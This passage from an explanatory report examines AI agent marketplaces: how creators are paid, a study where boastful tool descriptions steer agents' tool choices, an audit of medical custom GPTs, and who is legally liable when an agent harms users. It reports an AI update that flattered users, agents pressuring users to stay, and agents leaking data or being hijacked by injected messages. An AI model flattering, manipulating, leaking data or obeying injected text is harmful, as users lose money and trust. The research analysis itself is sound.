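The problem can also arise in a company's own products. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that flattered users and validated their anger and doubts, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had started training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably contributed to the change. Small live tests suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly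 off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and later called that the wrong decision. A marketplace that ranked or paid agents on similar signals would be relying on measures that failed to detect flattery in OpenAI's own product.

### Descriptions written to win an agent's choice

When an agent chooses between tools, it reads their descriptions, and the user may never see the alternatives. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how easily a creator can influence that choice. The researchers offered a model two tools that did the same thing and changed the description of one. Models favor whichever tool comes first in the list, so the researchers ran every test in both orders.

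Both GPT-4.1 and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B used the reworded tool more than ten times as much as the original when several changes were combined. The most effective single change was adding a confident claim about the tool's merits, which the researchers did nothing to make true. Across ten models, a tool with such a claim was used correctly in 82 percent of tests, compared with 7 percent for the same tool without it. Claims that a tool was popular or had a famous backer influenced GPT-4.1 but had little effect on Qwen.

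Some changes that raise use are good practice. Adding an example of how to use the tool raised use with both models, and the designers of the Model Context Protocol recommend it. To stop manipulation, a platform would have to forbid unsupported claims but still let creators explain their tools properly. Enforcing a rule about descriptions, like the one OpenAI already has for plugins, takes less work than judging a conversation, because the entire violation is in a short text that the platform holds.

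Usage pay makes this kind of manipulation more worthwhile than the others, since one sentence in a tool's description can affect every user's agent at once. The advantage would shrink if every creator did it, but honest creators would then have to boast too, just to be considered. When Faghih and colleagues set the two strongest kinds of description against each other, the models' choices split almost evenly. These tests compared identical tools and used models that are now more than a year old, and a newer model might ignore the wording when one tool is really better. MeshCore's confirmation step before a paid call protects the user's money, but a user who sees only the chosen service can't tell whether a better one was passed over.

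### What popular medical GPTs have in common

If careful agents attracted more use, the most popular agents in a store should be safer than the rest. *Do No Harm?* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood, 2026) examined this for medical custom GPTs. Between January 20 and 22, 2026, the researchers searched the GPT Store for 171 medical terms and removed irrelevant results by hand, leaving 6,233 GPTs. OpenAI's message limits made testing all of them impractical, so they selected the 1,000 with the most conversations, 250 at random from the middle and 250 from the bottom.

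An AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read each GPT's name, description and sample opening prompts. It then scored the GPT for four kinds of breach of OpenAI's rules: improper health consultations, scams, privacy violations and illicit activity. The researchers counted a GPT as a violator if its score was above 0.45.

| Group | GPTs tested | Over the violation threshold | Low factual accuracy (score below 0.8) |
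|---|---|---|---|
| Most used | 1,000 | 54.3% | 25% |
| Middle | 250 | 48.0% | 22% |
| Least used | 250 | 33.6% | 30% |

The researchers asked each GPT a diagnostic question from a set of medical exam questions five times and scored the answers for accuracy in four ways. Among the 1,000 most used GPTs, the correlation between these scores and the number of conversations was between −0.035 and 0.006, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. The number of reviews, whether good or bad, was almost perfectly correlated with use and had almost no relationship with accuracy.

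The researchers also looked at the 170 GPTs that connected to outside services, which may receive what a patient types. Of these, 97 (57 percent) had no privacy policy that anyone could open. The study lists no outside website for 62 of them, and the other 35 had broken links, services that no longer ran or links to a general website. Two years earlier, *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) had retrieved policies for 94 percent of 4,592 outside connections across the store, but it counted connections instead of GPTs, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Links also decay, and OpenAI's requirement that builders supply a policy before publishing does not keep it online.

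The violation figures deserve less confidence than the privacy ones. The 0.45 threshold came from a clustering method that splits any set of scores into two groups where they separate best, which may not be where patients start to come to harm. Human reviewers checked a fifth of the GPTs and agreed with the AI in about nine cases out of ten. However, the paper also reports a chance-corrected agreement of 0.95. Chance-corrected agreement can never be higher than raw agreement, so at least one of the figures must be wrong or refer to something else. The paper also gives slightly lower risk scores for the most used group than for the others, although more of that group crossed the threshold, and does not explain how both can be true.

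The difference between 54.3 and 33.6 percent is too large to be chance, but it may have causes other than manipulation. Popular GPTs probably have fuller listings, which give a scorer more to object to. Most disagreements between the human reviewers and the AI involved vague or incomplete listings. A GPT that openly promises a diagnosis may attract more patients and get a worse score. The accuracy test has a similar weakness, since it scored five GPTs at zero when they declined to offer medical advice. All of the GPTs ran on OpenAI's models, which limits how much their accuracy could vary and therefore how much users could reward it.

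Even so, the study is good evidence that safer agents don't become more popular in this kind of store. Patients rarely know enough to spot a wrong diagnosis, so they can't favor the agents that diagnose correctly. This undermines one argument for usage pay, that people return to agents because they are good. The argument may still hold where users can check the result, such as a wrong total from the budget helper.

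The study cannot show whether usage pay causes harm. OpenAI had paid only a pilot group of builders by usage, so few if any of these creators had that incentive. More than half of the most used GPTs crossed the threshold anyway. Ogundoyin and colleagues think their findings probably carry over to Poe's bots. Poe would be a more useful place to repeat the study, because creators there earn money from each message.

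Any effect of pay would probably be concentrated in the store's most-used GPTs. Of the 6,233 GPTs, 5,334 had fewer than 100 conversations each. At ten messages per conversation and a cent per message, each of those would have earned less than $10 in its lifetime. Only 121 had 10,000 conversations or more, enough to earn at least $1,000 at the same rate. The creators of those 121 would have the most to gain from manipulation, and a platform could have people read the instructions of all of them.

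### An experiment on payment rules

A platform could test whether usage pay encourages manipulation by assigning creators to payment rules at random. One group would receive a fixed monthly sum and another would be paid per message, with the rates set so that both groups earned the same on average. Otherwise the platform could not separate the effect of how creators are paid from the effect of how much they are paid. After six months, reviewers who did not know which group an agent belonged to would give every agent the same tasks. They would count how many replies the agent took to finish each task and how often it pressured testers to stay when they said goodbye. The platform would also ask users, some weeks later, whether the agent had helped.

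An experiment comparing usage pay with fixed pay would have to be fairly large. If 10 percent of agents pressured people to stay when their creators were paid a fixed sum, and 15 percent did when their creators were paid by usage, the platform would need about 700 creators in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Poe might have enough creators, but a small marketplace would not.

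Creators also compete for the same users, so an agent on usage pay could draw people away from one on a fixed sum. The experiment would then measure the difference between the two agents but not the damage to the marketplace. The platform could reduce this problem by assigning the same payment rule to a whole country or category, though it would then have fewer units to compare. It should also tell some creators their payment rule before they join, because an experiment limited to existing creators would miss people who might publish an agent for usage pay but never for a fixed sum.

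If agents in the two groups behaved alike, the platform would have good reason to look for other causes of manipulation, perhaps its rankings or the model itself. The results could also differ by kind of agent. If usage pay were harmful for companions but not for spreadsheet tools, a single rule for the whole marketplace would be a mistake.

### Paying for completed tasks

OpenAI now lets some major customers pay only when its AI completes a task, such as handling a customer support request, and Salesforce and others are trying the same, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*. A marketplace could also pay its creators by result. The budget helper that warned of the overdraft in its first reply would then earn as much as the one that took six replies, and the slower one would earn nothing extra by asking how money worries were affecting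 the household.

Holmström and Milgrom's argument also applies to this measure, because creators would work on whatever counted as completion and put less effort into what it left out.

| Basis of pay | How the bookkeeper could earn more without helping more | What the platform would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Each message | Spread one answer over several replies | Whether the user needed the extra replies |
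| Each completed task | Turn away families with messy accounts, split one job into several, or report a job as done too early | Whether the job was finished and stayed finished |
| A fixed sum for each agent | Publish many thin agents and neglect them | Whether each agent is any good |

Someone also has to decide when a task is complete. If the agent reports completion, it follows instructions the creator wrote. If the user reports it, they can avoid paying by saying that the bill was never dealt with. The platform could wait for an outside sign, such as the electricity company recording the payment, but few tasks produce one.

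Paying by result would also favor agents whose successes are easy to count. A tutor that explains fractions slowly and well might complete fewer tasks than one that hands over the answers. A companion has no task to complete, so a platform would have to pay its creator by use, by subscription or by a fixed sum. The evidence of manipulation is also strongest for companions.

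## Who answers for harm, the platform or the creator

Some agents will harm their users no matter what a marketplace pays creators for, and somebody has to bear the loss. Suppose a family installs a budgeting agent that the platform approved and the platform's assistant recommended. The family pays $30 over a few months, and the platform keeps 10 percent. The agent sends the family's bank statements to a third party, and a criminal uses them to pose as the bank and take $6,000. The creator signed up under a false name, and nobody can find them.

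No marketplace described so far has all of these features, but OpenAI's would if the company let plugin creators charge for advice and kept a share of the fees.

### What the contracts promise

OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025), which cover outside connections, including MCP servers, require creators to guarantee that their app obeys the law. Creators may use what a user sends only as needed to answer the request, must keep it reasonably secure, and must report breaches promptly. They also agree not to hide what the app does when they submit it. The budgeting agent's creator broke nearly all of these promises.

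The creator also agrees to indemnify OpenAI, which means covering its losses and legal costs if someone sues over the app. That promise is no use to OpenAI if the creator has vanished. The family is not a party to the contract, so it probably could not enforce the creator's other promises either. OpenAI may test or remove any app under the contract but accepts no obligation to monitor apps.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) state that third-party apps "are not developed or verified by OpenAI" and that people use them at their own risk. By enabling an app, the user instructs OpenAI to send it relevant data, and OpenAI disclaims responsibility for the data after that. OpenAI also warns users, in capital letters, not to add an app unless they know and trust the service behind it and have read its terms. This position is hard to reconcile with a product that recommends plugins to people who have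 never heard of them and gives some an "OpenAI Verified" badge.

Builders of custom GPTs are "solely responsible" for their instructions and for any output based on them, although OpenAI's model writes the output.

The *Poe Terms of Service*, archived by ConductAtlas, limit Quora's liability for a user's loss to what that user paid in the previous twelve months. A family that had paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240 of its $6,000. Creators, like all users, agree to cover Quora's losses from claims over their use of the service, under a clause reproduced in ConductAtlas' *User Indemnification*. Creators therefore carry most of the risk, though Quora controls the listings and can remove bots at its sole discretion.

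ClawHub requires far less of creators. If the budgeting agent had been a skill there in the early months, when any account at least a week old could publish, the family would have had no identified creator to sue and no promise from the registry to rely on.

### How developers respond to carrying the risk

For *Voice App Developer Experiences with Alexa and Google Assistant*, Seymour, Abdi and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 developers, half professionals and half hobbyists, and analyzed 27 of the interviews after setting aside three pilots. Developers felt that Amazon and Google had pushed risk and liability onto them and given them little support.

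Developers were not careful with privacy policies, although all of them knew the policies were their responsibility. They avoided writing them, and one said he had "found some really good privacy policies online and copied them." None described worrying about the consequences of an inadequate policy. Developers also often thought that Amazon's hosting service took care of security, so it was unclear whether either side was looking after the user's data.

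Some developers designed updates to avoid another review. One professional said that "if you can get away with doing a back end change you always would." These developers were honest and wanted to escape a slow and inconsistent process, but a thief could avoid review the same way.

Seymour and colleagues think platforms withhold guidance partly because they fear liability if a developer follows their advice and breaks the law. They also suggest that small developers have little to fear, since regulators seldom pursue them. The researchers want regulators to make platforms give guidance and recheck listings regularly, and they think the cleanest solution would be for platforms to require developers to host code where the platform can inspect it.

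The interviews are good evidence of how responsibility works in practice, but they can't show that the contracts caused the carelessness. A hobbyist who earns nothing might copy a privacy policy whatever the rules were. The study also includes nobody like the budgeting agent's creator, who never intended to keep the promises.

### Section 230 and the fake crypto wallet

Since the creator has disappeared, the family would have to sue the platform. In the United States the main obstacle is Section 230, a 1996 provision that bars courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider." A victim therefore cannot sue a platform for publishing someone else's content or failing to remove it. Platforms remain responsible for content they create and for legal duties that do not come from publishing.

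The case closest to the family's is the Ninth Circuit's *Diep v. Apple, Inc.* (2024). Hadona Diep and Ryumei Nagao downloaded Toast Plus, an app that posed as a cryptocurrency wallet, from Apple's App Store. They claimed it stole about $5,000 from Diep and $500,000 from Nagao, according to *Ninth Circuit Does More Ninth Circuit Things in its Latest Section 230* (Goldman, 2024).

The appeals court, which covers California and other western states, held that Section 230 barred the claims over approving, monitoring and failing to remove the app, because those were decisions about publication. Apple's review of the app did not change that. The court also rejected claims under state data-security laws, because the plaintiffs had not described an injury separate from Apple's role as publisher.

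But the court let the plaintiffs try again on consumer-protection claims over Apple's statements that its store was safe. Section 230 did not apply because Apple had written those statements itself, and Apple could not use its terms to disclaim liability for its own false or misleading statements. The decision is not binding precedent. Goldman, who comments on internet law, regretted that the court revived these claims.

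Victims have found it hard to recover losses by suing a platform over its own statements. In the Northern District of California's *Kapil v. Apple, Inc* (2025), one plaintiff had lost $1,236,000 through a fake cryptocurrency app and another about $120,000. The judge dismissed their claims, with permission to file again, because they had not shown which of Apple's statements they had read or how they had relied on them. She also noted that restitution covers only money the defendant received from the victim. The platform received $3 of the family's money, so restitution from it could not exceed that amount.

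Google has since defeated a similar suit on broader grounds. The plaintiffs alleged that Google falsely advertised its Play Store as safe despite the crypto-scam apps there. A federal judge in California found that Section 230 barred the claims, though the plaintiffs may amend them, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. The ruling is hard to reconcile with *Diep*, though the details of the complaints may explain the different outcomes.

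The *Diep* approach also gives platforms an incentive to claim less about their checks, because a platform that checks badly and claims nothing is safer from lawsuits than one that checks fairly well and advertises it. A cautious lawyer would advise a platform to drop the word "verified," which costs less than improving its checks.

### Casino apps and the platform's share

The platform's 10 percent cut might give the family another argument. People who lost money on casino-style apps, including one who estimates having spent $220,000, are suing Apple, Google and Meta for processing the payments. The apps sell virtual chips for simulated slot machines and never pay out cash. Each company requires apps from its store to use its payment system and takes a 30 percent cut.

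Judge Edward Davila ruled in 2022 that Section 230 barred claims over promoting the apps and giving their developers business support, but not claims over processing payments. The companies asked him to reconsider. In the Northern District of California's order in *In re Google Play Store Simulated Casino-Style Games Litigation* (2025), he applied a two-part test:

1. **Where does the legal duty come from?** Section 230 applies if the duty comes from the defendant's role as a publisher. Davila held that it did not, because a ban on processing gambling payments would apply equally to PayPal or Stripe, which are not publishers.
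2. **What does the duty require?** Section 230 also applies if the only way to comply is to monitor other people's content. Davila held that the companies had another way, which was to stop processing payments themselves and let developers use outside processors. Losing the commission would be expensive, but that did not make monitoring necessary.

The companies have appealed. Apple (2026) argues that the supposed payment duty is really a duty not to distribute particular content for pay. Google (2026) argues that distributing content for pay is itself publishing, and warns of sweeping liability for publishers. CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, argues that helping creators get paid is part of publishing their work. The plaintiffs answer that they are suing the companies as businesses that profit from illegal products, according to the *Brief of the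 Electronic Privacy Information Center as Amicus Curiae* (2026), from a privacy group that supports them. The appeal was still open on July 17, 2026, the date of that brief. MediaPost's *Tech Platforms Can't Shake Suit Over Casino Apps* reports that the litigation began in 2020. The courts are still deciding which claims may proceed.

Even if the casino plaintiffs win, the family may gain little. Getting past Section 230 only allows a claim to go ahead, and the family would still have to show that the platform broke a law. Many states let people recover gambling losses, but processing a payment for a budgeting agent is not illegal. Davila dismissed the casino plaintiffs' California claims for reasons unrelated to Section 230.

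The table applies these rulings to what the platform did in the family's case.

| What the platform did | Does Section 230 protect it? | What the family would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the agent and kept it listed | Yes, under *Diep* | No claim left to prove |
| Recommended it | Courts disagree | Proof that the recommendation was wrongful and caused the loss |
| Called it safe or verified | No under *Diep*, but a judge protected Google in a similar case | Proof that they read the statement and relied on it |
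| Took a share of the payment | No, under Davila's order, now on appeal | A law against taking that payment |
| Let the agent send bank statements to any address | Possibly not, if a court sees this as faulty product design | Proof that a safer design was practical |

Courts disagree about recommendations because they disagree about whose speech a recommendation is. Davila's 2022 ruling protected promotion in an app store. But in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that TikTok's algorithmic recommendations were its own speech and so fell outside Section 230. That argument seems even stronger when an assistant recommends an agent in a sentence that the platform's own model wrote.

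A product design claim fits this harm best because it concerns what the agent could do, not what anyone published. The Ninth Circuit has allowed such a claim against Snap over a feature that allegedly encouraged dangerous driving. The court has rejected others where the feature was itself a way of publishing content. A missing limit on where an agent can send files looks more like the Snap feature, but no ruling cited here decides the question for agents.

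In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, held in *California v. Meta* that a platform cannot immediately appeal when a judge denies it Section 230 protection. Platforms there now have more reason to fear a claim that survives a first attempt to dismiss it. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, that services will face long and expensive lawsuits as a result. The casino companies reached the appeals court differently, because the trial judge certified their appeal.

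### The European Union's rules

If the family lived in France, the platform would have weaker protection from liability. Under Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that stores other people's content is not liable for it as long as it does not know that the content is illegal and acts quickly once it does. Against a claim for damages, it also loses protection if it knew of facts that made the illegality obvious. Voluntarily reviewing listings does not remove the exemption, so approving the agent would not count against the platform, but an earlier, detailed complaint that the agent was leaking statements probably would.

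An exception for consumer law applies to platforms where consumers make contracts with traders, if an average consumer would believe that the platform itself, or someone under its authority or control, was supplying the product. The Act's preamble gives examples, including a platform that fails to show clearly who the trader is, or one that markets the product in its own name.

An agent marketplace is more exposed to this exception than a shopping site. The budgeting agent appeared inside the platform's assistant, which had recommended it, and the family may never have seen a separate company's name. A prominent label with the creator's name would help the platform, but less if the name was false.

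The Act also requires these marketplaces to collect each trader's name, address, phone number and email address, a copy of an identity document or equivalent, payment account details and any trade registration before the trader can sell. The platform must make its best efforts to check that this information is reliable, and must show buyers the trader's contact details. Users can seek compensation under Article 54 for losses caused by a platform's breach of the Act.

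The platform's liability would therefore depend largely on why nobody can find the creator. If the platform never asked for identification, the family could argue that this breach caused their loss. But if the creator fooled a reasonable check with forged documents, the platform may have done all that the Act requires. The tracing rules generally exempt companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets, and hobbyists offering free agents may not count as traders, so a small open registry could fall outside the rules on both grounds.

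The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is less promising for this case than it looks. It treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Victims must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Manufacturers are also liable for defects they introduce through later updates, and they cannot exclude liability by contract.

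Under the directive, a platform can be liable when it appears to be the supplier, as in the Digital Services Act's exception, and the victim has no responsible company in the EU to sue. The platform avoids liability if it names such a company, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request. If the creator can't be traced, the platform would probably have nobody to name.

But the directive covers only death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of personal files. Its preamble rules out claims based only on financial loss or a breach of privacy, so the family could not use it to recover the $6,000. The family could make a claim if the agent had deleted their photographs.

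The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. A skill that a hobbyist gives away on ClawHub may therefore be exempt, but it probably would not be if the hobbyist charged per call.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation fits the leak better. It lets people claim compensation, including for distress, from an organization that harmed them by breaking data-protection rules. OpenAI's developer terms describe OpenAI and the creator as separately responsible for the data each handles, but courts look at who actually decides how data is used, regardless of the contract's labels. The family would have to show that the platform itself had broken the rules, perhaps by handing over entire statements when the agent needed only totals.

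### Who is the provider of a customized agent

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on the "provider" of an AI system, meaning whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name or trademark, whether free or paid. A bookkeeper who publishes a budget helper under a business name seems to fit. If the platform sold the helper under its own brand, the platform would be the provider.

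The definition is less clear for someone who only writes a page of instructions. The bookkeeper could argue that this is using ChatGPT rather than developing a new system, which would make them a "deployer" with fewer duties. The platform would remain the provider of the underlying model either way. The European Commission's guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation, and writing instructions takes none. There is no such numerical test for systems.

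The Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for model providers began a year later. The duty to design systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI applies from August 2, 2026. Lawmakers originally set the same date for most of the rules on high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The delay matters little for a helper that sorts a family's spending, which would not normally be high-risk.

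The EU AI Act imposes fines but does not compensate victims. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

### The British code for app stores

The UK government published a voluntary code of practice for app stores and developers in December 2022. It asks store operators to check apps for security and privacy before listing them, and to give people a way to report malicious ones. Once an operator has confirmed that an app is clearly malicious, it should remove the app within 48 hours and review others from the same developer. Operators should also give developers clear feedback when they reject an app.

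Britain wrote the code before the main agent marketplaces existed, but most of it would fit them. Reviewing the creator's other listings would catch someone who had published the same leaking agent under several names from one account. The code gives the family no right to compensation, though a court might consult it when deciding what a careful platform would have done.

### Liability for whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

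These laws divide responsibility according to who published, supplied or promised something. Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, proposed a different test in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), which is to ask who could have avoided the accident at the lowest cost. Applied to agents, the argument is:

1. People take precautions when the precautions cost them less than the harm they expect to pay for.
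2. Users, creators and platforms face very different costs for preventing the same leak.
3. If the party with the lowest cost has to pay for leaks, it will prevent those that are worth preventing.
4. Users cannot negotiate with a platform over its terms, so private bargaining won't correct a rule that puts the loss on the wrong party.

Therefore the law should put the loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply.

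Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 agents and 500,000 users, and data leaks cost users $1 million a year. The platform could spend $400,000 a year limiting where agents can send data, which would prevent 60 percent of the losses. A creator could do the same for one agent with ten hours of work worth $500, and a user could spend an hour, worth $20, checking an agent before installing it.

| Who pays for leaks | Expected loss per year | Cost of precaution | What happens |
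|---|---|---|---|
| Each user | $2 | $20 | Users take the risk |
| Each creator | $100 | $500 | Creators take the risk |
| The platform | $1,000,000 | $400,000, saving $600,000 | The platform builds the limits |

The platform prevents most leaks only when it has to pay for them. These figures are invented, but the platform has a real advantage because it can build a limit once for every agent.

The argument works differently for each source of harm. A dishonest creator can prevent the leak at no expense by not stealing, but liability won't deter this creator, who doesn't expect to be found. The platform is the next candidate for liability because it can check creators' identities before paying them. If it had to pay for the harm whenever it could not find the creator, it would have good reason to make those checks work.

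When a stranger's hostile message hijacks an honest agent, its creator can do little to make the model more resistant. The platform chooses the model and can limit what the agent may do, so it should usually pay for the harm. That changes if the agent runs on the creator's own server, where the creator controls those limits. On OpenClaw, the agent runs on the user's machine, and the party that could most easily prevent the harm may be whoever wrote the agent software, not the registry that listed the skill.

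When an attacker takes over an honest creator's update, the creator could have protected the publishing account and the platform could have examined the update before releasing it. If only one of them pays for the harm, the other has less reason to take precautions. Sharing the loss preserves some incentive for both, but a court would have to decide the shares.

Courts would find it hard to decide in every case who could have prevented the harm most cheaply, and a simple rule may do nearly as well. The creator could be liable first, and the platform would pay whenever it could not identify a creator able to pay. In the family's case, the platform would owe the $6,000 and could try to recover it from the creator. The EU's product directive has a version of this rule, but it requires the platform only to name someone, not to check that they can pay.

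### Over-removal, closed stores and small creators

The most serious objection to making the platform liable is that it would remove good agents along with bad ones, because it would pay for all of the harm but receive only a small part of the benefit. Suppose an agent brings the platform $50 a year, and the platform puts the chance of a leak at 1 percent a year and the likely cost at $10,000. Its expected liability is $100 a year, so it drops the agent, even if people get $2,000 a year of value from it.

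The platform could instead charge the creator an extra $60 a year, a fair price if its risk estimate were right. But it can't estimate the risk of an unfamiliar agent well, and some creators earn too little to pay. It may be better to make the platform liable only when it has skipped reasonable precautions, such as checking who receives the money. That would reduce unnecessary removals, but it would leave some families uncompensated when the platform had taken those precautions.

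Liability could also give platforms an excuse to close their stores to rivals. One professional developer told Seymour and colleagues that Amazon held up a voice app and then rejected it under a newly added policy. He said a company owned by Amazon launched an app with the same feature about six weeks later. This is one person's account, and Amazon may have had other reasons, but the rejection happened without any new liability. Requiring platforms to give reasons and hear appeals would help against both problems. The Digital Services Act already requires reasons for removals, and OpenAI's developer terms include an appeals process.

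Small creators and small registries might suffer most, since a single lawsuit could close a community registry. That risk is the strongest reason to exempt non-commercial registries, as the EU's tracing rules largely do. People who install skills from exempt registries would then bear their own losses, and the registries should tell them so before they install.

The objection is weaker for creators on commercial platforms, who already carry a heavy legal risk. OpenAI's developer terms limit the company's liability under those terms to $100 but put no limit on what a creator might owe it under the indemnity. If a stranger's message hijacked the bookkeeper's honest helper and the family sued OpenAI, the bookkeeper could have to pay OpenAI's legal costs. Making the platform responsible for the harms it can prevent most cheaply would protect both the bookkeeper and the family, provided the law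 stopped the platform from passing the cost back to creators.
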